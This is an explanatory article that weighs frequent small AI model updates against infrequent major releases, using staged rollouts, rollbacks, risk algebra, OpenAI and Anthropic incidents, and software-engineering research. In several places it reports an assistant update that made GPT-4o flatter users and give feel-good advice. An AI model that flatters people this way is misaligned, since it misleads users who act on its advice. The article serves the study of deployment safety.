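# Whether frequent small updates to AI models are safer than infrequent major releases

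## What is a model update, and how does it differ from a major release?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company keeps changing the assistant while people use it, even though they know it by one name. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question in January 2026 and again in June got answers from two different models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had adjusted each model at least once during that time.

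A *model update* is a change to a model already in use that keeps its name or its place in the product. A *major release* is the launch of a new model, which the developer usually announces and documents as such. Developers disagree with some of their critics, and sometimes with each other, about whether many small updates or a few large releases do less harm to the people they affect.

### How a deployed assistant changes

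New post-training is the most extensive change a developer can make to a model short of building a new one. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, from which it learns language and facts, and then post-train it to shape how it answers. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers, some written by people and the rest by existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each one counts. Suppose, for example, that there are two signals, and that a blunt, correct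 answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a vaguer, flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66, and training produces a blunter model. If accuracy makes up only 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.60, and training produces a more flattering model even though nobody asked for flattery.

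A developer can change a model's behavior without training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. New wording can take effect as soon as it goes live. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two such edits. In May 2025, the company reworded GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026, it made a much broader change in the same way, giving GPT-5.2 Instant, the model that then answered most everyday questions, a more conversational default personality.

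A developer can also leave the model and its instructions alone and change the settings under which it runs, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, how much text it can take in, or which of several models a given question goes to. For example, on 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time on two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened a third setting, the one for people who had asked for extended reasoning. Until OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, those users got less reasoning than they had selected, from a model whose name had not changed.

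Finally, the developer can swap in a new model. On 5 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant for all ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A swap to something like GPT-6 is clearly a major release, but the numbered versions in between are harder to classify. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 as "the next upgrade to the GPT-5 series" and headed its entry for GPT-5.3 Instant with the word "Update". On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced both an adjustment to the existing model for paying customers and a new default model for everyone on the free plan. The law has its own tests for when a modified model counts as a new one, but it is better to judge safety by what changed than by how the change is labelled.

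### Five properties that come apart

People who argue about "small, frequent updates" usually mean several properties at once. There are at least five, and a developer can set each more or less separately.

*Frequency* is how often changes go into live use. That one is easy to count.

The *size* of an update is harder to measure, because the size of the edit may not match the size of its effect on behaviour, and only the edit is easy to inspect. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that it was still researching how to measure and describe such differences.

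*Testing* is how thoroughly the developer looks for problems before release. Many of these problems are regressions, which are things the earlier version did acceptably and the new version does worse. A new version can be better on average and still have many regressions. Developers do some of their testing on the public through A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The developer then compares their responses, such as thumbs-up ratings or patterns of use. An A/B test can only find problems that its measurements detect, and ratings may go up if the new version is worse in a way that users enjoy.

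*Reach* is how many people receive the change at once. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Exposure, the number of people using a version multiplied by the time they use it, indicates how much opportunity a fault has had to do damage. Some rollouts leave little time to learn from each stage. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later, and customers on the cheaper Plus plan a few hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* page. The October release of GPT-6 for everyday chat went to paying customers on one day and began reaching free users the next. A day is long enough to notice that the service keeps crashing, but probably too short to notice that the assistant gives slightly worse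 advice.

*Reversibility* is how easily the developer can undo the change by returning users to the earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring picked up a rise in flagged content. A rollback restores the old behaviour but does not undo decisions that people made on the new version's advice. Users may also be able to switch back themselves, which is sometimes easier after a major release. OpenAI generally keeps a replaced model available to paying customers for 90 days, so those who disliked GPT-5.5 Instant could return to GPT-5.3 Instant during that time. Its entries for updates made under an unchanged name offer no such choice, so users who preferred the previous week's version of GPT-5.5 Instant could not return to it.

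Two invented cases show that a change can rank low on one of these properties and high on another. Suppose an assistant has 700 million users, about the weekly figure that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in September 2025. Each user counts as one user-day of exposure per day. One night an engineer adds a sentence to the system prompt asking for warmer replies, and by morning every user has it. The edit is tiny and the team could delete it in minutes, but they have tested it on at most a handful of sample conversations, and it makes the assistant encourage people who describe reckless plans. The company notices after three days. Exposure is 700 million users times 3 days, or 2.1 billion user-days.

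Now suppose the same company tests a wholly new model for months, then gives it to 1% of users for thirty days. The model has the same fault, which the tests missed and nobody notices until the thirty days are over. Exposure is 7 million users times 30 days, or 210 million user-days. If the fault is equally bad in both versions, the new model does a tenth as much damage as the very small update, despite being a much larger change.

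This example does not show that large changes are safer, because swapping the audiences and durations reverses the result. If the extra sentence is shown to 1% of users for three days, it produces 21 million user-days of exposure, while the new model, given to everyone for a month, produces 21 billion. The difference here comes entirely from how many users received the change and how long it took to notice the fault. In real cases size may also matter, since a larger change may well contain more faults, but showing that an update is small is not enough to show that it is safe.

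### How fast releases now come

The table uses ChatGPT's release notes to measure how often one developer changes its model. It lists the changes OpenAI announced to its default model for everyday questions over roughly a year. "New version" means a model with a new number, and "update" means a change to a model that keeps its number.

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant replaces GPT-5 Instant | New version |
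| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | New version |
| 22 Jan 2026 | More conversational default personality | Update (system prompt) |
| 10 Feb 2026 | More measured tone, key information first | Update |
| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | New version |
| 16 Mar 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases at the end of answers | Update |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | New version |
| 28 May 2026 | Easier to read, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Update |
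| 24 Jun 2026 | Better at advice, planning and shopping questions | Update |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted for Plus and Pro; GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for free users | Both |
| 7 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 | New version |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Shorter, less flattering answers, mainly for free and signed-out users | Update |

The table lists twelve changes in 351 days, an average of 32 days apart, with gaps ranging from 13 to 62 days. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year or so, from May 2024 to the start of May 2025. The pace seems to have increased a good deal, though the counts are not directly comparable because "major" may exclude small adjustments of the kind the table includes.

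The table probably understates how much changed. It leaves out the separate models for longer reasoning, coding and voice, the smaller models that take over when a user hits a usage limit, and changes to settings, such as the reasoning-time mistake in January. It also relies on two incomplete public lists. At the end of October 2026, the ChatGPT notes had no entry for the 29 October update, but the company's separate notes on models did. The aggregator Releasebot reproduces those notes in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The notes on models, however, omit the changes of 24 June and 6 August. A user would have had to check both lists to find out when the assistant last changed.

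Some of the changes also look like corrections to earlier ones. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January and more "measured and grounded in tone" 19 days later. The company did not describe the second change as a correction of the first, and it may not have been one. Still, twelve releases may not all change a model in the same direction, so the number of releases is a poor measure of how much the model has changed overall.

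### The question

A developer that releases often may also change its model more over the year. If its users come to more harm, the cause could be the extra change rather than the schedule. A comparison that isolates the schedule has to hold the total amount of change fixed. For example, two developers could start on 1 January with identical models and equal numbers of users, and finish on 31 December with models that are again identical but very different from the originals. One developer would get there in two releases and the other in twenty-four.

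The question is whether dividing the same total change over a year into more releases reduces harm. Harm here means all harm to users over the whole year, so one terrible week and a long run of slightly bad ones both count. With the total change fixed, twenty-four releases must on average be a twelfth as large as two, but the schedule doesn't determine how thoroughly each release is tested, how many users it reaches or how easily it can be reversed. A developer with twenty-four releases might test each as thoroughly as a rival tests its two, or spread the same testing budget across all of them. It might start every release with 1% of users, or send each one to everybody overnight. Much of the disagreement is about which of these practices a faster schedule tends to bring with it.

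## What does each side argue?

The argument for frequent small releases is older than AI assistants. In 2009 Timothy Fitz, a programmer at the chat start-up IMVU, described how his team released new code about fifty times a day. An automated system tested each change for nine minutes and sent it to users if it passed. Startup Lessons Learned's *Continuous deployment and continuous learning* (2009) reprints part of his account and gives his answer to the suggestion that IMVU should release less often. Fitz accepted that this might reduce downtime, but he thought that mistakes would still get through, and that the team would spend far more time on rework and react by releasing even less often.

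In their book on continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready to release at any time, Jez Humble and Dave Farley say that frequent releases differ little from one another, which makes each one less risky and easier to roll back (quoted in Jagger, *Continuous Delivery*). The case for frequent model updates uses much of this reasoning and adds a claim about society.

### The case for frequent small updates

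The argument has five premises.

1. Testers cannot foresee everything before release. Fitz wrote that no automated test is as "brutal, random, malicious, ignorant or aggressive" as all of a product's users together. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3, a language model that it opened to outside developers in 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared for risks such as misleading political content, and then caught people using the model to promote dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies.

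2. A small change does limited harm. If a release alters only one thing, fewer things can go wrong with it. Continuous Delivery's *Four Principles of Low-Risk Software Releases* (2012) includes small batches among its four principles and claims that continuous deployment, done well, lowers the risk of any individual release. That is a claim about one release, and says nothing yet about the total over a year.

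3. A fault is easier to trace when little has changed. Home Office's *Make small changes* (2023), the British interior ministry's advice to its engineers, points out that when a test fails, a recent change is the likely cause. Suppose a developer has altered one reward signal and the model starts flattering people. The developer knows where to look. If it altered six things at once, there are 63 combinations of one or more changes that could be responsible.

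4. The developer can reverse a bad step. The Home Office gives this as another benefit of small changes, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists the ability to pause or roll back among the things that must accompany testing. Going back is also cheaper after a small step, because users lose little else. A rollback after a major release takes away improvements that people have come to rely on, which gives the developer a reason to put up with the fault.

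5. Society adapts better to gradual change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued this in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted people, policymakers and institutions to have time to experience such systems and regulate them while the stakes were still fairly low.

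Defenders conclude that a developer will do less harm by dividing its changes into many small releases, but some of these premises support other policies equally well. The premise that testers miss things supports a staged rollout, which is also possible with a major release, as when OpenAI began GPT-3 as a private beta. Altman's point about society concerns what AI systems can do, so it has little bearing on an update that makes answers shorter or warmer, as many of ChatGPT's updates in 2026 did. The case for small updates in particular therefore depends mostly on the claims about limited harm, tracing and reversal.

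### From GPT-2 to checkpoints

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions when it announced the model in February, the second in May, the third in August and the full model in November. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and the largest had 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the company held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

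*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI and its research partners used some of that time to study the model. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Programs for detecting machine-written text had accuracy rates only in the low to mid 90s per cent, and OpenAI thought they would probably need at least 99.9%. The company planned to publish the full model but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third version, could still change that plan. It published the full model three months later, having found minimal evidence of misuse.

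GPT-2's staged release is an imperfect precedent for model updates. At each stage, OpenAI released a larger model rather than changing one already in use. It could hold back the next model, but because people could download and keep each version, it could not withdraw one after releasing it.

Altman's 2023 essay applied the idea of gradual release to AI as a whole. He argued that developers who deployed less powerful versions first would face fewer situations in which they had only one chance to get things right. In April of that year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal (quoted in Willison 2023). He suggested deploying successive checkpoints of one training run, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Brockman contrasted this with OpenAI's "historical approach of infrequent major model upgrades" and thought that early and frequent contact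 with reality would expose mistaken predictions.

Suppose a training run lasts twelve weeks. The developer could release only the finished model, or it could save a copy every two weeks and release six models in turn, each slightly better than the last. If a dangerous ability appears between the third and fourth copies, the developer first encounters it in a model that has trained for at most two weeks since the ability appeared, rather than the four to six weeks it would be with a single release.

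A drawback of the proposal is that each checkpoint would need its own post-training and testing before it could serve as an assistant. The proposal also covers only part of what developers now do. Successive checkpoints of one training run become more capable, whereas new post-training can change a model's behaviour in any direction, including reversing earlier changes. Brockman's reasoning is therefore stronger for changes in what a model can do than for changes in how it treats people.

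### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its case for iterative deployment on the view that AI progress is continuous. On this view, each system is one step in a series, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. If progress were discontinuous, AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world at a single moment, and developers would have to treat present systems with far more caution than their apparent power called for. OpenAI says it used to hold the discontinuous view, and gives its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of acting on it.

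Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he praised most of the statement but objected strongly to this passage. Brundage said that the release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He denied that a belief in sudden leaps had played any part in the release. He worried most that treating the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

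The documents from 2019 support Brundage on how the release worked. They describe separate stages with research in between, and they cite misuse as the reason for withholding the larger models, which is a risk whether or not AI advances in leaps. Whether OpenAI was too cautious is harder to settle. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew at the time what the full model would do. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has been more self-critical. Looking back on GPT-2, he called it "a big problem" to justify present policy by imagined future risks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

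This matters for model updates because the two accounts give different reasons for thinking small steps are safe. OpenAI's 2025 statement stresses that each system is only one step beyond the last. Brundage gives more weight to what the company learned and shared between steps, and that takes time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. GPT-2's release stages were about three months apart, but OpenAI now changes ChatGPT's everyday model roughly once a month, which leaves less time to learn from each change before the next.

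### The case against

The opposing argument also has five premises.

1. Every release carries some risk, however small the change. OpenAI itself wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after it withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. If even a trivial change can go badly wrong, a developer that releases more often takes that chance more often. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it.

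2. Developers scrutinise small changes less. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it published system cards for big new launches. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* judged that OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update prematurely, despite having promised "rigorous measurement". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

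3. A fault reaches a vast public at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and conceded that a single default could not suit them all. Willison told Fortune that people might make important decisions about their lives on the strength of advice meant only to make them feel good.

4. Users cannot tell what changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. A user who doesn't know that the assistant has changed has no reason to treat its advice more carefully than the day before.

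5. Commercial pressure favours speed. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the company had repeatedly put profit ahead of safety. Mowshowitz adds that the pressure spreads, because once developers get used to releasing models the moment they are ready, their rivals do the same.

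Some of this also applies to major releases. A company can send a new model to everyone overnight and rush it to market for the same commercial reasons. The argument counts against frequent updates in particular only if each release adds a risk of its own that doesn't shrink with the size of the change, or if developers who release more often test each change less.

### What the two sides share

Three of OpenAI's best-known critics, Brundage, Adler and Leike, were among the eight people who wrote its 2022 account of GPT-3, which recommended "continuous iteration" together with risk analysis before release and a small first audience. Adler's later criticism of OpenAI is compatible with support for gradual release. In a New York Times essay that Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* describes, he argues that OpenAI does too little about the harm its product may do to users in mental distress.

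Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the approach works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He criticised OpenAI because he doubted its releases fitted this description, since some new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

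*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends outside audits during a staged release. It proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

Defenders of frequent updates mostly want strong tests. In *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, Humble says that releasing often requires comprehensive automated testing. He reports that Hewlett-Packard's printer software division cut its development costs by about 40 per cent with this method, and says it could not have done so without a large and continuing investment in test automation. He also wants software made of parts that engineers can test and release separately. A language model is harder to divide this way because the same parameters help produce answers on every subject.

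Fitz, too, qualified his claims. When DevelopSense (2009), a blog about software testing, criticised IMVU for releasing code without manual testing, Fitz replied there that continuous deployment prevents regressions but does not by itself produce good software. Altman wanted independent audits before new systems came out, and said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In July 2026 OpenAI still called testing before deployment essential.

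A few critics object to iterative deployment itself, as well as to thin testing. Marcus sees the practice as an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" when developers should first make sure, in a closed environment, that it is safe. Chaudhry has called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Most of the others disagree about whether a developer that releases every few weeks will keep testing each change properly.

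### Which premises are empirical

Almost all of the claims on both sides are empirical. The claim that small changes do limited harm is false if small edits often produce large shifts in behaviour. Records of past faults can show whether developers trace and reverse small changes sooner than large ones, and comparing the tests that developers run on updates and on launches can show whether updates get less scrutiny. Commercial pressure exists, but whether it affects updates more than major releases is an open question. Critics don't deny that testers miss faults, since their complaint about the GPT-4o update is that OpenAI's testers failed to stop one. Altman's claim about society is also empirical, but it is almost impossible to test because there is no second society that received the same technology all at once.

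Evidence cannot settle the whole dispute, however, because part of it is about values. Brundage asked of GPT-2 how much proof of danger a company should need before it delays a release, and the answer depends partly on values. Chaudhry's charge is also partly moral. Even if frequent updates reduced the total harm over a year because the developer learned from each one, the people it learned from would still not have agreed to take part, and a lower total would not satisfy someone who objects to that. The objection also applies to major releases.

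## How does release frequency change the expected harm?

Dividing a year's changes into more releases makes each release less risky, but it also gives the developer more chances to make a mistake. Simple algebra shows when one effect outweighs the other. The numbers in it are only illustrative.

### Counting regressions

Let C be the total change that a developer makes to a model over a year, and n the number of equal releases that deliver it. Each release then has size s = C/n. Suppose the chance that a release brings a harmful regression is

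r(s) = a + bs + cs²

Here a is the risk that every release carries, even one that changes almost nothing. The term bs grows in proportion to size, because twice as many changes contain about twice as many mistakes. The term cs² covers changes that are harmless alone but harmful together. It grows with the square of size, because doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could interfere.

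Multiplying r(s) by the number of releases, and writing C/n for s, gives the expected number of harmful regressions in a year:

n × r(s) = na + bC + cC²/n

The term bC is the same for any number of releases. As n increases, na rises and cC²/n falls, so the expected number of regressions falls at first and then rises. Its slope with respect to n is a − cC²/n², which is zero at the minimum, n = C√(c/a).

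With C = 12, one unit is an average month's change. If a = 0.005, b = 0.01 and c = 0.005, the best number of releases is 12 × √1, or twelve.

| Releases a year | Size of each | Chance of a regression in each | Expected regressions a year | Expected harm a year, if harm is proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 24.5% | 0.49 | 2.94 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 52 | 0.23 | 0.76% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

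Twelve releases a year cause about one regression every four years, half as many as two releases a year. Weekly releases cause more than monthly ones because the fixed risk per release alone adds up to 0.26 expected regressions a year (52 × 0.005). The exact number of releases matters little near the one that minimizes regressions, since six and twenty-four a year both give 0.27.

### The fixed risk and the checks

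The fixed risk of 0.005 per release could arise if even the smallest candidate had a 5% chance of being harmful and the developer's checks missed 10% of harmful candidates. The fixed risk, a, covers mistakes like OpenAI's reasoning-time error of January 2026. With c unchanged, a would have to be about a nineteenth as large for weekly releases to cause the fewest regressions.

Better checks do not necessarily favour either schedule. If the developer halves the share of harmful candidates that get through, whatever their size, a, b and c all halve, and so do regressions. The best number of releases is still twelve.

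The result changes if releasing more often makes the checks worse. *Towards Release Strategy Optimization for Apps in Google Play* (2017) notes that releasing too frequently leaves less time to run tests. Suppose a developer has a fixed annual testing budget, and the share of harmful candidates its tests miss rises in proportion to the number of releases, from 10% with twelve to 43% with fifty-two. Fewer releases are then always better, with 1.71 regressions a year from weekly releases, 0.24 from monthly ones and 0.08 from two large ones.

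The assumption is harsh for ordinary software, where a small change may need only a small test. It is more plausible for a language model, whose parts are hard to test separately, so the developer may have to repeat the whole set of tests for each update. Developers can also focus their checks on the riskiest changes, as *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes for program code. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of the severe faults. To catch a much larger share with the same amount of delay, the system's designers trained a model on past faults to identify the changes most likely to cause one.

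### If small changes do small harm

Counting regressions gives the same weight to a slightly worse tone and a habit of encouraging reckless plans. Defenders of small updates would object that a small change usually does less damage when it goes wrong. If the harm from a regression is proportional to the size of the release, and a regression in a release of size 1 does one unit of harm, then the expected total harm is n × s × r(s). Because n × s is always C, this equals C × r(s).

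Smaller releases are now always safer, because r(s) keeps falling as s shrinks. In the last column of the table, weekly releases do about a thirtieth of the harm of two large ones. The fixed risk also stops being a problem, because each extra release adds another chance of a fault, but the fault is proportionally smaller.

That result holds only if harm shrinks in full proportion to release size. If harm grows with the square root of size, so that a release four times as large does twice the damage, expected harm is lowest at 36 releases and rises beyond that. The dispute therefore depends largely on the value of a and on whether small changes do only small harm. For language models, the second point is doubtful enough to need its own evidence.

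The advantage also disappears if testing misses a larger share of faults as the number of releases rises, as in the fixed-budget example. If harm is proportional to size, the two effects cancel and the best number of releases is again twelve.

### Exposure

A fuller formula for harm includes exposure, multiplying the severity of a fault by the number of users affected and by the total time the developer takes to notice and undo it. In *Know thy enemy*, Google engineer Matt Brown ranks the risks to online services similarly. He adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. His formula has no term for severity because it counts minutes in which a service misses its targets, and an assistant that gives bad advice may still meet those targets.

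If the developer of the assistant with 700 million users needs three days to notice a fault and one to undo it, each fault causes 2.8 billion user-days of exposure. At the regression rates in the table, the expected exposure is 670 million user-days a year with monthly releases and 1.1 billion with weekly releases. A developer that releases weekly can reduce its expected exposure to the monthly level by finding and undoing faults in 2.4 days instead of four, which is possible if small changes are easier to trace and reverse.

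A staged rollout makes a much larger difference. If only 1% of users have the new version until the developer notices the fault, the weekly figure drops from 1.1 billion to 11 million. Brown recommends estimates likely to be within a factor of ten of the truth. With inputs that rough, the difference in expected harm between weekly and monthly releases in this example would be too small to detect, but the benefit of a staged rollout would still be clear.

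The small audience only helps if the developer notices the fault before widening access. Google's *Canarying Releases* requires a way to give a change to a subset of users and a way to judge whether the change is good or bad. If a fault takes 20 days to notice and the developer widens access after seven, most of the exposure still happens. A developer that releases weekly could limit each version to its first 1% of users for 20 days, but it would then be testing about three versions at once.

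### When updates overlap

Slow detection also weakens the claim that small changes are easy to trace. Suppose again that a fault takes 20 days to notice. A developer that releases weekly will have put out three versions in that time and will have to work out which one introduced the fault, while a developer that releases monthly will usually have only one to suspect.

The weekly developer has to search through about three weeks' worth of changes across three releases, while the monthly developer has to search through a whole month's worth in one release. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) criticizes large batches of code changes because isolating the faulty change takes more resources. But the weekly developer can no longer assume that the latest release caused the fault, and undoing the fault is harder. Going back to the version before the fault also removes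 two later updates, while removing only the faulty update produces a combination that nobody has tested.

In spring 2026, users complained for a month about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change with a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and it withdrew the instruction four days later because it had made the model worse at coding.

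The three changes affected different users at different times, and only the first two overlapped, for twelve days. Together they looked like a general decline in quality. Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and two unrelated changes helped to hide the bug of 26 March. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. The company has since promised that any change that might make the model less capable will be rolled out gradually, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

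Anthropic had earlier had a similar problem with the systems that run its models. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, and the company did not immediately connect the rise in complaints with that change. It admitted that it had no clear way to link complaints to each of its recent changes.

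These cases also show that a new change can interfere with anything already in use, whereas the term cC²/n counts only interference between changes in the same release. Anthropic says the instruction about short answers did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". In 2025, removing an old workaround exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden since December 2024. If changes in different releases interfere as often as changes in the same one, splitting them up avoids no interactions. The third term is then cC² on every schedule, and the schedule with the fewest releases causes the fewest regressions.

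That is too pessimistic if testing each change against the live version catches some of these interactions. Slow releases can cause them too. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a payments failure at Google in March 2022. Engineers removed a database field after deleting all the code that used it, but one part of the system was updated so slowly that its live version still needed the field. The paper recommends shorter gaps between rollouts, with proper testing.

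### The cost of waiting

The formula also leaves out the benefits of a change, including fixes for existing harm. If work finishes at a steady rate and waits for the next release, the average wait is 91 days with two releases a year, 15 days with twelve and three and a half with fifty-two. The loss from this delay falls as n rises, like the interaction term, so including it raises the best number of releases. If the loss from delay were three times the loss from interactions, the best number in the example would double to twenty-four. Innolution's *U-curve optimization* describes the same trade-off for batches of any kind of work, between the cost of handling each batch and the cost of holding finished work.

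*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models when an administrator should install a security patch. Installing it at once may break the system, but waiting leaves time for an attack. The chance that an apparently good patch is faulty falls as other people try it, while the chance of an attack rises. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the expected loss from installing it is no greater than the expected loss from leaving the system unpatched.

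Suppliers had revised or withdrawn 20 of the 112 patches that the researchers examined. Half of those faults took more than 17.5 days to discover, long enough for a developer that releases weekly to issue two more versions. The researchers suggested waiting ten or thirty days before installing a patch, but admitted that this would work much less well if everyone did it, because someone has to install a patch for its faults to be found. Users of an online assistant generally cannot delay an update, but the developer can use a staged rollout to choose who receives it first.

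### Published models of release timing

Most of the classic research covers when to release a product once, with little on how often to update it. A standard model by Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto starts with a fixed stock of faults. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) lists the model's assumptions, including that each failure prompts an immediate search for its cause. The expected number of faults found by time t is K(1 − e^(−dt)), where K is the expected total number of faults and d is the rate at which testing finds each one, so testing finds many faults early and fewer later.

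*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) uses this to choose a release date by weighing the cost of more testing and delay against the extra cost of fixing faults in use. With 100 faults and a detection rate of 5% a week, testing finds about five faults in the first week. If each fault costs 10 more to fix after release and a week of testing costs 20, testing is worth its cost until it finds only two faults a week, after about 18 weeks. If testing or delay is expensive enough, the best policy is not to test at all.

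These assumptions fit a stream of model updates badly. Each update can add new faults, so the total isn't fixed, and people may not recognize a flattering answer as a failure and investigate it. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* drops the usual assumption that testing stops at release. When testing continues, the best release date is earlier, yet the software is more reliable throughout its life. Suman, Mishra and Anand (2016), in *A Decision Support System to Choose Optimal Release Cycle Length*, found very little research on how long the gap between releases should be. They offer a method for choosing which features fit into the next cycle, but it does not estimate harm to users.

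Economic models show why a company might not choose the release schedule that does least harm. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a repair costs about the same however many customers receive it, so a larger market encourages a seller to release a buggier product early and patch it later. *Patching the Cloud* finds that a seller running the software on its own computers, as the makers of AI assistants mostly do, maximises profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. However, the seller in *Sell First, Fix Later* still releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because waiting also harms customers. *Patching the Cloud* does not conclude that fewer bugs would be better for the public either.

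## What has software engineering found about release frequency and stability?

Software teams have released far more updates than AI developers have, and researchers have spent more than a decade studying how often those updates go wrong. The best-known work comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). DevOps means bringing together the people who write software and the people who keep it running. DORA's founders began surveying software professionals in 2013, and it became part of Google Cloud in 2018. One founder, Jez Humble, had already recommended frequent releases in a book, so he was testing a view he held.

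### DORA's surveys

Each respondent answers for the main application or service they work on. DORA's original two measures of speed are deployment frequency and lead time, which is how long finished code takes to go into live use. The original two measures of stability are the change failure rate, which is the share of changes that degrade the service and need a repair or a rollback, and the recovery time, which is how long the team takes to restore service afterwards. Respondents mostly choose from ranges, such as "between once per week and once per month". The researchers then sort teams using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar answers. For several years they called the groups elite, high, medium and low.

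According to *State Of Dev Ops Report* (2019), a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, the fastest teams in the 2019 survey released more than once a day and reported that 0–15% of their changes failed. The slowest released once every one to six months and reported that 46–60% failed. Medium teams, which released between once a week and once a month, also reported 0–15%, which weakens the survey's support for frequent releases. The survey therefore found no difference in failure rate between releasing monthly and releasing several times a day, although a range that wide could hide one.

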